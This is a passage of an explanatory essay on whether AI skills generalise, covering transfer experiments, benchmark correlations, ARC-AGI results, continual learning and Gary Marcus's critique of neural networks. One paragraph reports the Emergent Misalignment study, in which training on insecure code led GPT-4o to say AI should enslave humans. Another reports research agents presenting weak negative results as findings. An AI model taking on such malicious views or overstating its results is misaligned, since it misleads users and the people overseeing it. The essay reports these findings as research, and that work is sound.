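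The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a 309-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, makes the opposite claim about code, that training the model as a coding agent also improved its performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. Yet improving one skill tended to make others worse, so Xiaomi built the model piecemeal. Its engineers trained separate teacher models for search, coding, mathematics and other domains, then trained one student model to imitate them all. The student matched or nearly matched the best teacher on most tests, but its creative-writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

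If variety produces transfer, developers don't need an environment for every job, and Ng's view is too pessimistic. Developers still have to supply the variety, but a model can generate many of the tasks. None of these experiments shows how far the benefit extends beyond tool use.

### A narrow lesson with wide effects

Narrow training can also change a model much more widely than intended. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security holes without mentioning them. The model then gave malicious or otherwise alarming answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

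None of the coding answers were about enslaving anyone. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned many kinds of character during pretraining, and that training on sabotaged code made it more likely to act like a malicious one in general. This is far transfer of a disposition rather than a skill. Training can make a model more inclined to write like a careful lawyer, but that won't teach it a statute it has never read. The result fits the idea that training on a narrow task has broad effects when it changes which existing behaviour a model produces.

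### One factor behind many benchmarks

Benchmark scores seem to show much more generality than the transfer experiments do. Epoch AI ranked models on 17 benchmarks and measured the correlation between pairs of rankings, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 across categories, so a model that ranks high in one subject usually ranks high in others.

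Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the same pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum captured about half the variation, and every benchmark listed had a positive weight. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found strong positive correlations among 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. Psychologists see a similar pattern in people's test scores and call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence.

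The pattern has two possible explanations in models. The last two columns of this made-up table show what each explanation predicts for a new test that nobody prepared for.

| Model's year | Mathematics | Coding | Law | New test, if one ability drives everything | New test, if developers prepared each subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| 2024 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 45 | 26 |
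| 2025 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 65 | 27 |

Suppose a company's models improve in mathematics, coding and law at exactly the same rate, so that one factor accounts for all the differences in their scores. The company may have improved a single underlying ability, or it may have had three teams that each added 20 points a year to their own subject. Epoch AI calls these the "deep" and "contingent" explanations, and points out that ordinary benchmark scores look much the same under both.

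A good surprise test is hard to find, because outsiders don't know what laboratories have trained on. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would bias any search for unusual tests. A laboratory could get better evidence by working on one subject alone, with a full-sized model, and publishing how its performance on all the others changed. Comparing models of the same age would also help because, as Epoch AI notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates the correlations.

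The "Claudiness" in the title is a second, much smaller factor. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics, and the five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, but its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, although the factor was only borderline statistically significant and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

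Both explanations are probably partly right. More pretraining improves a model in many subjects at once, and a company that can afford it can also afford to prepare the model for each benchmark separately. The common factor is therefore weaker evidence of generality in models than in people, who seldom prepare separately for every part of an intelligence test.

### Tasks that a program can't check

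If far transfer is weak, RL should mainly improve performance on tasks that a program can score. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Advances in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, fit that description.

Their main evidence about open-ended work is a study that all three co-wrote. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished AI papers to agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power for experiments and web access. The original researchers graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

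The agents did all the engineering without help. They also proposed research directions much like those of the original researchers, but rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. The agents consulted AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent. The agents had useful criticism, so the lack of an automatic check can't be the whole reason they failed.

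The study covered only two papers. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions and had spent months on their own approaches to the same questions. The study also had no comparison with human researchers given the same six days, and many good ones would have produced something that a top conference would reject. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways, but stronger models have appeared since.

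Some of the evidence on the other side comes from the same group. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues had an agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It made two errors, and a person had to step in for only one of them. However, much of that job is easy to check by seeing whether the app runs and whether Apple accepts it.

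AI-written research has also passed peer review. In 2025, the company Intology reported that a leading language-research conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues give such successes little weight because a developer can submit many papers and report only those accepted. Peer review is also inconsistent. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

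Reinforcement learning can also be used on open-ended tasks. Xiaomi's engineers had a language model grade answers against detailed written criteria, and used the grades as rewards. A laboratory could do the same for legal advice or business plans, but the results would be limited by how well someone can write down what makes the advice or plan good.

Testing two papers in one summer can show a gap, but not that it is growing. To show growth, researchers would have to give successive models similar open-ended work, as Kapoor and colleagues plan to do, and compare progress on it with progress on checkable tasks. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation in Asterisk, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra asked Narayanan what would follow if training on games and code began to transfer well to areas where data is hard to collect. He agreed that such transfer was the kind of thing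 to watch for.

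## Learning from few examples and learning on the job

People's skills don't always transfer far either, but an accountant who knows nothing about wiring can learn to rewire a lamp in an evening and still know how a month later. This takes both sample efficiency, the ability to reach a given level of skill with little experience, and continual learning, the ability to gain lasting knowledge and skill during use, after training has ended.

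A learner can be good at learning from few examples but not at learning on the job, or the reverse. Someone with severe amnesia might learn a card game in ten minutes but have to relearn it the next morning. A spam filter that is retrained every night keeps learning, but it needs millions of messages to do so. A model with both abilities could learn a new domain from its users, which would weaken Ng's argument.

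### A child's words and a model's tokens

The simplest way to check Ng's claim that people get further with less material is to count words. BabyLM, a competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, puts a child's exposure at no more than about 100 million words by age 13. Alibaba pretrained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion words at roughly three-quarters of an English word per token.

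27,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 270,000

At the child's rate, hearing that many words would take about 3.5 million years.

The ratio exaggerates the difference for language alone. Qwen3 also learned programming, a good deal of medicine and more than 100 languages, which is more than any 13-year-old knows. In 2023, the first year of the BabyLM competition, the best models trained on 100 million words did better on its tests than some models trained on trillions, though they often went through the same text many times. A network can evidently learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears.

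A child also has a head start from evolution, but whatever a child inherits has to fit in the genome. The genome holds about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. Qwen3's training text would fill something like 140 terabytes. The genome is too small for a large store of facts, but it has room for the plan for a very good learner. Evolution may therefore explain why children need so few words, but it doesn't make the models any more efficient.

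Children also see, touch and act. Yann LeCun has estimated that by age four, a child's eyes have sent the brain about 10^14 bytes, which is close to the size of the text used to train Qwen3. Yet blind children learn to speak fluently, so sight can't account for most of the difference. Action may matter more, because a toddler who is unsure what "heavy" means can pick something up, whereas a model in pretraining gets whatever sentence comes next.

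The best objection is that pretraining may be the wrong stage to measure. A trained model can learn from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Suppose a shop codes "two red chairs" as CH-R-02 and "five blue desks" as DE-B-05. Given those two lines, a model will code "three green lamps" as LA-G-03. Its weights don't change, but processing the examples together with the request changes the probability of each token it produces. On this view, pretraining resembles evolution more than childhood, because it produces a system that then learns quickly.

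It is hard to tell whether the model learned from the two examples or recalled its training data. Codes like these are common on the web, so the model may have used the examples only to select a pattern it had already learned. A fair test needs tasks unlike anything in the training data.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, an AI researcher, set out to build such a test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system gains skill at new tasks, given its prior knowledge and experience. His full formula is long, but in simplified form it is:

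intelligence ∝ average over tasks of [skill gained × difficulty of generalising ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system knew before it started, and experience is the information it received while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same unfamiliar game, and each starts with 10 units of prior knowledge. If one needs 90 units of experience and the other needs 990, the faster learner scores ten times as high (1/100 compared with 1/1,000).

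Only knowledge relevant to the task counts, so a model isn't marked down on a grid puzzle for having read about medicine. But nobody knows how much relevant information trillions of tokens contain. Chollet therefore built his puzzles from ideas that nearly everyone has from early childhood, such as that objects persist and that one thing can be inside another. ARC Prize, which he co-founded, similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

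### A worked puzzle and three versions

Each puzzle in Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must produce the missing grid in another pair. This invented example is smaller than most of the puzzles. The letters stand for red, blue, green and yellow, and the dots for empty cells.

```
Example 1           Example 2           Test
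R . .     R . .     G . .     G . .     B . .     ? ? ?
. B .  →  . R .     . . Y  →  . . G     R R .  →  ? ? ?
. B .     . R .     . Y Y     . G G     . R .     ? ? ?
```

After the first example, a solver might guess that blue turns red. The second example has no blue or red, so that guess can't explain why yellow turned green. Both examples fit the rule that the shape takes the colour of the top left corner. In the test, the red shape should therefore turn blue and the corner should stay as it is. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answer to one doesn't help with the next.

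Version 1, from 2019, has puzzles of this kind on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. They take people about 30 seconds on average, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Version 2, released in March 2025, keeps the format, but its puzzles need several steps of reasoning, such as applying rules in sequence or working out what a symbol means. They take people about five minutes.

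Version 3, released in March 2026, is the set of games without instructions that GPT-6 Astra played so well. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to find out by experiment what the keys do and how to win. Later levels combine what earlier ones taught. The score for each level depends on the number of moves:

level score = (moves by a typical successful person ÷ moves by the model)²

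If people need 10 moves, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Extra credit for using fewer moves than people is capped, and later levels count for more. Thinking between moves doesn't affect the score, so the formula measures how much experience of the game a model needs.

### Scores, costs and people

The table shows progress on the first two versions. Competition entries ran without internet access on limited hardware, and the scores come from different hidden test sets, so small differences mean little.

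| Date | System | Version 1 | Version 2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner, using program search | About 20% | | |
| 2024 | Best competition score, using extra training during the test | 53.5% | | |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 88% | | About $4,500 |
| November 2025 | Competition winner | | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | 54.2% | $11.65 and $15.72 |
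| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | |
| December 2026 | Competition winner, Yi-Chia Chen | | 91.25% | |

The Batch calculated that the cost of scoring about 90% on version 1 fell roughly 390-fold in a year. The 24% entry, described in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), was far cheaper still.

ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in about six months. In April, when the best models scored below 1%, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* (2026). Two new models that spring did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, but scores rose quickly after that.

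| Released or tested in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Best official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

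A harness is the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The best scores, listed in ARC Prize's *Results*, include some from runs with a harness that uses each company's own way of managing memory. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives most of the autumn scores on the standard harness.

The models are still expensive. ARC Prize spent $18,817 on Astra's best run through 55 games, or about $340 a game. It paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished. But Astra needed about half as many moves per level as the typical person who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer moves than models even after models could finish the games.

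The human standard is lower than ARC Prize's "100% solvable" suggests. On version 1, two people scored 97% and 98%. On version 3, ARC Prize kept a game if at least two of its ten testers finished it. A game that only one person in ten can finish would still have about a 26% chance of being kept. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about version 2 and estimates typical human performance at around 50%. GPT-5.2 had reached that level by December 2025 at $1.90 a task. The post notes that people had received $5 a task plus a fee for showing up.

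One forum critic, momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the choice of measure had produced it. The squared penalty does give slow players very low scores. ARC Prize softened the scoring by comparing models with the median successful player on each level instead of the second-best (*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Measured against that average, the gap in spring was still real but about half as wide as the headline implied.

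### General ability or practice on similar puzzles

High scores on versions 1 and 2 are probably due in good part to training on similar puzzles. ARC's data files represent colours as numbers, such as 3 for green. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model the numbers without mentioning colours or naming the test. The model's reasoning still mentioned "Green (3)", so it had evidently seen ARC data in training.

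Developers can also create practice material by having a model invent and solve puzzles. A program checks the answers, and the model trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few of the test's hidden puzzles would be very unfamiliar to the model. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Ng would recognise the method as piecemeal improvement, even though the test was designed to resist it.

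Version 3 is harder to prepare for. Its hidden games use mostly different mechanics from the 25 public ones, and ARC Prize excludes systems with software written specially for the games from its official leaderboard. ARC Prize had seen how badly such software could carry over from one game to another. With one harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Still, a company could secretly train a model on thousands of games it made itself, and ARC Prize would have no way of detecting this from the leaderboard.

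The leaderboard shows that a model can score high on version 2 and still do poorly on version 3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on version 2 but only 2.6% on version 3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored only slightly higher on version 2, at 83.9%, but got 72.4% on version 3. The gap on version 3 may exist because Claude was trained on games, or because it is better at exploring and remembering over many moves. The two models may also have run with different harnesses.

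Some of the improvement came from the harness. OpenAI found that the original harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as accepting different settings for different companies if they report both the settings and the cost.

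Better memory can't explain most of the rise, though, because the best score on the standard harness went from 0.5% to 81.2% between March and November. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's jump in July to stronger reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The best models can now work out small, unfamiliar games from less experience than most people need. That seriously weakens any claim that LLMs can only recall what they trained on. It is much weaker evidence about their ability to learn a job, where the rules change and there is no clear signal that a task is complete. ARC Prize plans to launch a fourth version in early 2027 that will test whether AI can invent new ideas.

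### Why a released model stops learning

A company usually serves the same weights to millions of people. If those weights changed with every conversation, something the model learned from one law firm might appear in its answers to another. Giving each customer separate weights would prevent that, but servers are cheapest to run when many customers share one set. Users can also train a shared model to behave badly. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from people on Twitter, and within a day it was posting abuse. If the weights kept changing, a company would also have to keep testing the model for safety after release.

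Another technical obstacle is that new training can damage a model's old skills, which doesn't usually happen to employees learning something new. For example, a small Llama model became worse at shopping after it was trained on household chores.

### What notes, long prompts and retrieval can replace

The simplest way to give a model with fixed weights new information is to keep the whole conversation in its prompt, but a longer prompt takes more computation to process, and every model has a limit on prompt length. A model can also write notes and read them later. With retrieval, software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the current request and adds them to the prompt.

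Results on version 3 show how much these methods can do. Astra wrote notes in a shorthand it made up for each game. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", listed changes to two mechanisms in the order Astra meant to make them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that keeps files of rules it has confirmed and guesses it has ruled out. The system scored 75.6% on version 3's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games.

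In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further with a harness called Schema. It has the model write each game's rules as a computer program, compare the program's predictions with what happens, and use the program to plan its moves. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4%, up from 13.3% on the same public games, with no change to its weights. Some of the gain came from rerunning the games that went badly and keeping the better score. People also designed the procedure with this kind of game in mind, so the result partly reflects their intelligence as well as the model's.

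Notes work best for things that someone can write down. If a client wants her invoices in Welsh, a one-line note works as well as remembering it. It is much harder to write down how to tell which late-paying customers are in real trouble, because an experienced clerk draws on hundreds of cases and may not be able to state the rule. Software could store all those cases, but it would have to find the relevant ones each time, and the model would have to infer the lesson from them again. A game that takes a person eight minutes hardly tests this kind of learning from long experience.

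### Changing the weights during use

The alternative is to let the model keep training. In test-time training, software makes variants of a puzzle's few examples, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and the model trains on them briefly before it answers. This method produced the 53.5% score on version 1 in 2024, and the team that won in 2025 used it too.

Deep learning doesn't always need pretraining on trillions of words. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half on about 1,000 puzzles, including the worked examples from the test puzzles. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. By late 2026, another network trained from scratch, with 76 million weights, had reached 35.7% on ARC-AGI-2. Neither network can do anything except ARC puzzles.

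Developers usually throw away what a model learns in test-time training after the test, but continual learning requires changes that last. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a model to write its own study material about a passage and then learn from it. Its accuracy on questions about the passage rose from 33% to 47%, even though the passage was no longer in the prompt. But as the model studied more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

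Lin and colleagues (2025) reduced this forgetting in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They used a network with a large bank of memory slots and changed only the slots that a new fact activated unusually strongly. After the model learned a set of new facts, its score on an older set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary training on the same facts. An 11% loss would still be too large for learning on the job if it recurred with each new batch of facts. Isolated facts are also easier to add than the judgement of an experienced clerk.

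SEMI, a method reported in the same issue of The Batch as Ng's letter on piecemeal progress, lets an LLM take in a new type of data from as few as 32 examples. Osman Batur İnce of the University of Edinburgh and colleagues began with existing encoders, networks that turn images, sound or video into lists of numbers. They then trained another network, the projector, to translate those numbers into a form that Llama 3.1 8B could use. This training took about 50,000 to 600,000 examples per dataset.

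They then trained another network to generate an adapter from a few examples. The adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts the projector to a new kind of data. The language model's own weights stayed fixed throughout. With 32 captioned astronomical images, SEMI scored over 215 on a measure of how closely its captions matched people's, while the next-best method scored 105. SEMI also beat the alternatives on satellite images and motion-sensor readings. On diagrams of molecules, training the projector further worked better than SEMI once there were a few thousand examples.

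SEMI is a small counterexample to the idea that every domain needs its own large dataset, because it learned to adapt to scarce data by training on plentiful data. But the 32 examples only connected the language model to an encoder that could already process the new data. If a kind of data had no encoder, someone would have to build and train one first.

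## Marcus's argument that neural networks extrapolate badly

People can often pick up a rule from four examples and apply it to a case unlike any of them. Marcus built his argument about neural networks on a task of this kind. In *Relations between Variables*, the third chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he sets readers a small puzzle:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
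| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |
| 1111 | ? |

The people he asked answered 1111. A simple neural network that has trained only on numbers ending in 0 answers 1110.

### Why the network answers 1110

Marcus used a multilayer perceptron, which has one input unit for each digit, a hidden layer in the middle, and one output unit for each digit. Every connection has a weight. After each example, the training algorithm changes the weight between an input unit and a hidden unit by this amount:

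change in weight = −(learning rate) × (error signal at the hidden unit) × (value of the input)

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the error signal is 0.5. A weight falls by 0.05 if its input digit is 1 and doesn't change if the digit is 0, because the update is multiplied by the digit. The last input digit is 0 in every training example, so its weights keep their random starting values, and the network learns nothing about a final 1.

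The correct value for the last output unit is always 0 in the training examples, so training lowers its output until it gives 0 whatever the other digits are. The first three output units are trained on both 0 and 1, and they learn to match their inputs. Given 1111, the network therefore outputs 1110.

The fourth output unit doesn't benefit from the first three having learned to copy, because training adjusts the connections into each output unit according to that unit's own error. Marcus calls this training independence. Adding more hidden units or more layers made no difference in his simulations.

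He also tried exposing the network to the missing digit through another task. An extra input specified whether to copy a number or invert it, turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1. He trained the network to invert all 16 four-digit binary numbers but to copy only some of them, always with the same digit set to 0. It still couldn't copy 1111.

Marcus himself says the network's answer isn't a mathematical mistake. "Copy every digit" and "copy three digits, then write 0" both fit the four examples perfectly. People prefer the first rule because they treat the four columns alike, and nothing makes the network do so. People don't always generalise so freely either. In one experiment he cites, researchers secretly altered the feedback people received when they pointed at one or two targets with a computer mouse. People adjusted their aim much more near those targets than farther away. Marcus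 claims only that in some kinds of thinking, including language, people can apply a rule to a whole class of cases.

### Rules over variables

Marcus uses "a rule over variables" to mean something like the algebra people learn at school. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) lists four ingredients of such a rule. In y = x + 2, *x* and *y* are variables, 3 is an instance, setting *x* to 3 is a binding, and addition is an operation. Because addition works on every number, the rule gives the right answer even for a number nobody has added before, which a table of remembered sums would not do.

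English speakers seem to have a rule like this for verbs, since they can add "-ing" to any verb, even one they have just heard, such as "outgorbachev". Marcus's best-known evidence comes from a 1999 experiment with seven-month-old infants. For two minutes, the infants heard made-up sentences with either an ABA pattern, such as "ga na ga", or an ABB pattern. They then heard sentences made entirely of new syllables and looked longer towards the ones that broke the pattern. Since no syllable was familiar, the infants must have learned something about the pattern itself.

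Marcus never argued that neural networks can't follow rules. A network with one input unit, one output unit and a connection weight of 1.0 will copy any number, because the whole number passes through one connection. But it can't learn a phone book, in which each name goes with an arbitrary number. The binary network can learn such pairings, and the same flexibility lets it treat the last digit differently from the others.

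### Networks that can copy

One objection to Marcus's argument is that a better network can learn the copying task. In *Extrapolation in NLP*, Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) trained five simple networks on even numbers and tested them on odd ones. The plain network had an average squared error of 0.99, while the other four each had an error below 0.0001.

One of the four swapped the code, representing the digit 1 as 0 and the digit 0 as 1. The last input was now always on during training, so its weights could change. Mitchell and colleagues call this a cheap hack, since it would fail if another digit had always been 1 during training. Another of the four used convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position, so whatever the network learns about the first digit also applies to the last. This solution is more principled, but its designers built in the assumption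 that positions behave alike. Mitchell and colleagues agree with Marcus that the underlying problem is common throughout machine learning.

Transformers, the networks behind LLMs, copy well for a different reason. Their attention mechanism lets them look up an item anywhere in the input and reproduce it in the output. *Repeat After Me* (2024) proves that a small transformer can copy strings whose length is exponential in its size. State space models, a rival design, compress what they have read into a memory of fixed size, so they can't copy a long string unless that memory is enlarged in proportion to the string's length.

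LLMs can also do the infants' task. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama3-70B two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern made from random tokens, then asked it to complete a third. It was right 95% of the time. The researchers then copied internal activity from one problem into another to see which parts of the network changed the answer. They found three stages, each carried out by attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. In the sequence "cat dog cat, sun pen sun, key cup", early heads label each word by its role, A or B. Middle heads predict that an A comes next. Late heads fetch the word that currently fills role A, "key".

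In 2001, Marcus argued that such successes are evidence for rules that operate on variables, because a network that copies well has the needed operation built into its design. Less than a year after the infant study, other researchers had built at least nine neural models of its result. According to Marcus, every model that captured the result contained an operation that applied to all instances of a variable, whether or not its makers said so. One relied on an outside teacher program that checked whether two syllables were the same.

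Marcus's reply is testable because he says that a successful network whose parts don't correspond to variables, bindings and operations would count against him. He therefore can't describe every successful network as symbolic. The finding of Yang and colleagues supports him by this test, since Llama's three stages look very much like operations over variables.

A newer study provides stronger evidence against the idea that designers must build such operations in. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. To test whether a network had an internal variable, they replaced its signal for one pattern with its signal for the other and counted how often its answer changed to match.

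| What varied in training | Less variety | More variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200: about 0% of answers flipped | 100,000: 100% |
| Number of different tokens | 100: 5% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |

Li and Webb then removed three features of transformers that seemed useful for handling symbols, one at a time, but the share of flipped answers stayed at about 90% or higher. Even multilayer perceptrons, the general type of network that failed Marcus's copying task, developed the same signs of variables. In another test, they trained networks with each token in only one role, then reversed the roles. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, but those with larger vocabularies handled the reversal.

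This doesn't refute the arithmetic behind the copying example, because the tokens in the reversal test had all appeared in training, whereas the final 1 never had. The networks also needed far more examples than infants could hear in two minutes, though the infants had already been listening to speech for seven months. Still, the result suggests that Marcus was right that abstract reasoning requires variables, but too pessimistic about how a network can get them. With varied enough data, ordinary training can produce something like a variable without anyone designing it.

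### From the copying example to a case about AGI

Marcus's larger argument is spread over two decades of writing. It has four steps:

1. People often apply a relation to every member of a class, including members unlike any they have met.
2. Networks trained on examples do this reliably only near those examples, unless they have operations over variables.
3. The world keeps producing cases far from any training data.
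4. So deep learning alone won't produce a general intelligence that people can rely on.

An optimist can accept the first three steps but reject the conclusion by arguing that broad enough training gives networks the operations they need. Another response is that an LLM trained on much of the web seldom gets inputs far from its training data. Marcus replies that such a system works until an unusual case arises, and that nobody can tell in advance which case will make it fail.

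*Deep Learning* lists ten limits of the technique as it stood in 2018. Deep learning needed a lot of data, transferred poorly, and had no natural way to represent the hierarchy of clauses in a sentence. It struggled to draw conclusions that a text didn't state. It was opaque, was hard to combine with existing knowledge, and couldn't by itself tell causes from correlations. It also assumed a stable world, gave answers that people couldn't fully trust, and was difficult to engineer with.

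Some of Marcus's examples are out of date. He invented the word "schmister", a sister aged between 10 and 21, and said that deep learning had no way to learn an abstraction from a definition. Any current chatbot can use the word after reading a one-sentence definition. He also cited a test in which the average accuracy of 16 reading-comprehension systems fell from 75% to 36% when researchers added a distracting sentence to the passages, but those systems are long obsolete. His complaints about opacity and engineering have held up better, because developers still can't inspect a model's weights and guarantee how it will behave in an unfamiliar case.

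Two years later, Marcus proposed a remedy with four parts.

| Part | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid design | Neural networks to learn, symbols to apply rules | DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined networks with a search through possible moves |
| Knowledge | General facts, often about causes | A broken bottle leaks, whatever its colour or size |
| Reasoning | Conclusions drawn from general facts | All people are mortal, so Plato was |
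| Models of the world | A record of particular things that changes as they do | A shelf with two books holds three after someone adds one |

Marcus tested these ideas on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. When the prompt said that six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, GPT-2 gave the number of frogs as seventeen. Marcus blamed the error on GPT-2 not keeping any record of the frogs. He admitted that the older approach had serious problems too. Engineers had spent thousands of person-years since 1984 writing common sense into a system called CYC, with little commercial result. CYC could reason impressively about *Romeo and Juliet*, but only after people had translated the plot into logic by hand. He called a hybrid of the two approaches necessary but not sufficient.

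Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Marcus objected that Sutton's examples, such as Go and speech recognition, were closed problems, while common sense is open-ended. LLMs have since learned a great deal of common sense from general training on text. This supports Sutton's argument on this point, although he now considers LLMs a dead end.

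### Combining known commands in new ways

If a network has a rule for "twice", it should be able to do anything twice. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2018) tested this on recurrent networks, the usual design for language before transformers. They used about 20,000 simple commands, such as "run twice", which meant RUN RUN.

When the researchers trained a network on a random 80% of the commands, it got 99.8% of the rest right. In another test, they trained it on "jump" only by itself and on the other verbs in all their combinations. It got 1.2% right on new commands such as "jump twice". A similar test with "turn left" gave 90.3%, probably because the action of turning left also occurred within many other commands. When they trained a network on short action sequences and tested it on longer ones, the best score was 20.8%.

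In *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network* (2023), Lake and Baroni solved much of the problem by changing how they trained a standard transformer. Every practice episode used a new miniature language that gave the same words different meanings. The network saw a few phrases with their meanings and had to work out new combinations. Remembering a word's meaning from an earlier episode didn't help, so the network had to learn how to combine whatever meanings it was given.

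After learning a made-up language from a few examples, the network gave the answer that the rules required 82% of the time, compared with 81% for 25 human participants. It scored at least 99.78% on three tests of new combinations from the 2018 set, including the one with "jump", but got every item wrong on the test with longer sequences.

Like Li and Webb, Lake and Baroni found that suitably varied practice produced rule-like behaviour in a network they had given no explicit rules. Marcus can point out that his argument predicts the failure on longer sequences, and that people had to design the practice. Current LLMs do much better on harder tests of the same ability, such as ARC-AGI-2, though training on similar puzzles probably helped.

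### Apple's puzzles

The most widely discussed recent evidence for Marcus's view came from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, on puzzles whose difficulty could be raised one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs, 255 for eight and 32,767 for fifteen.

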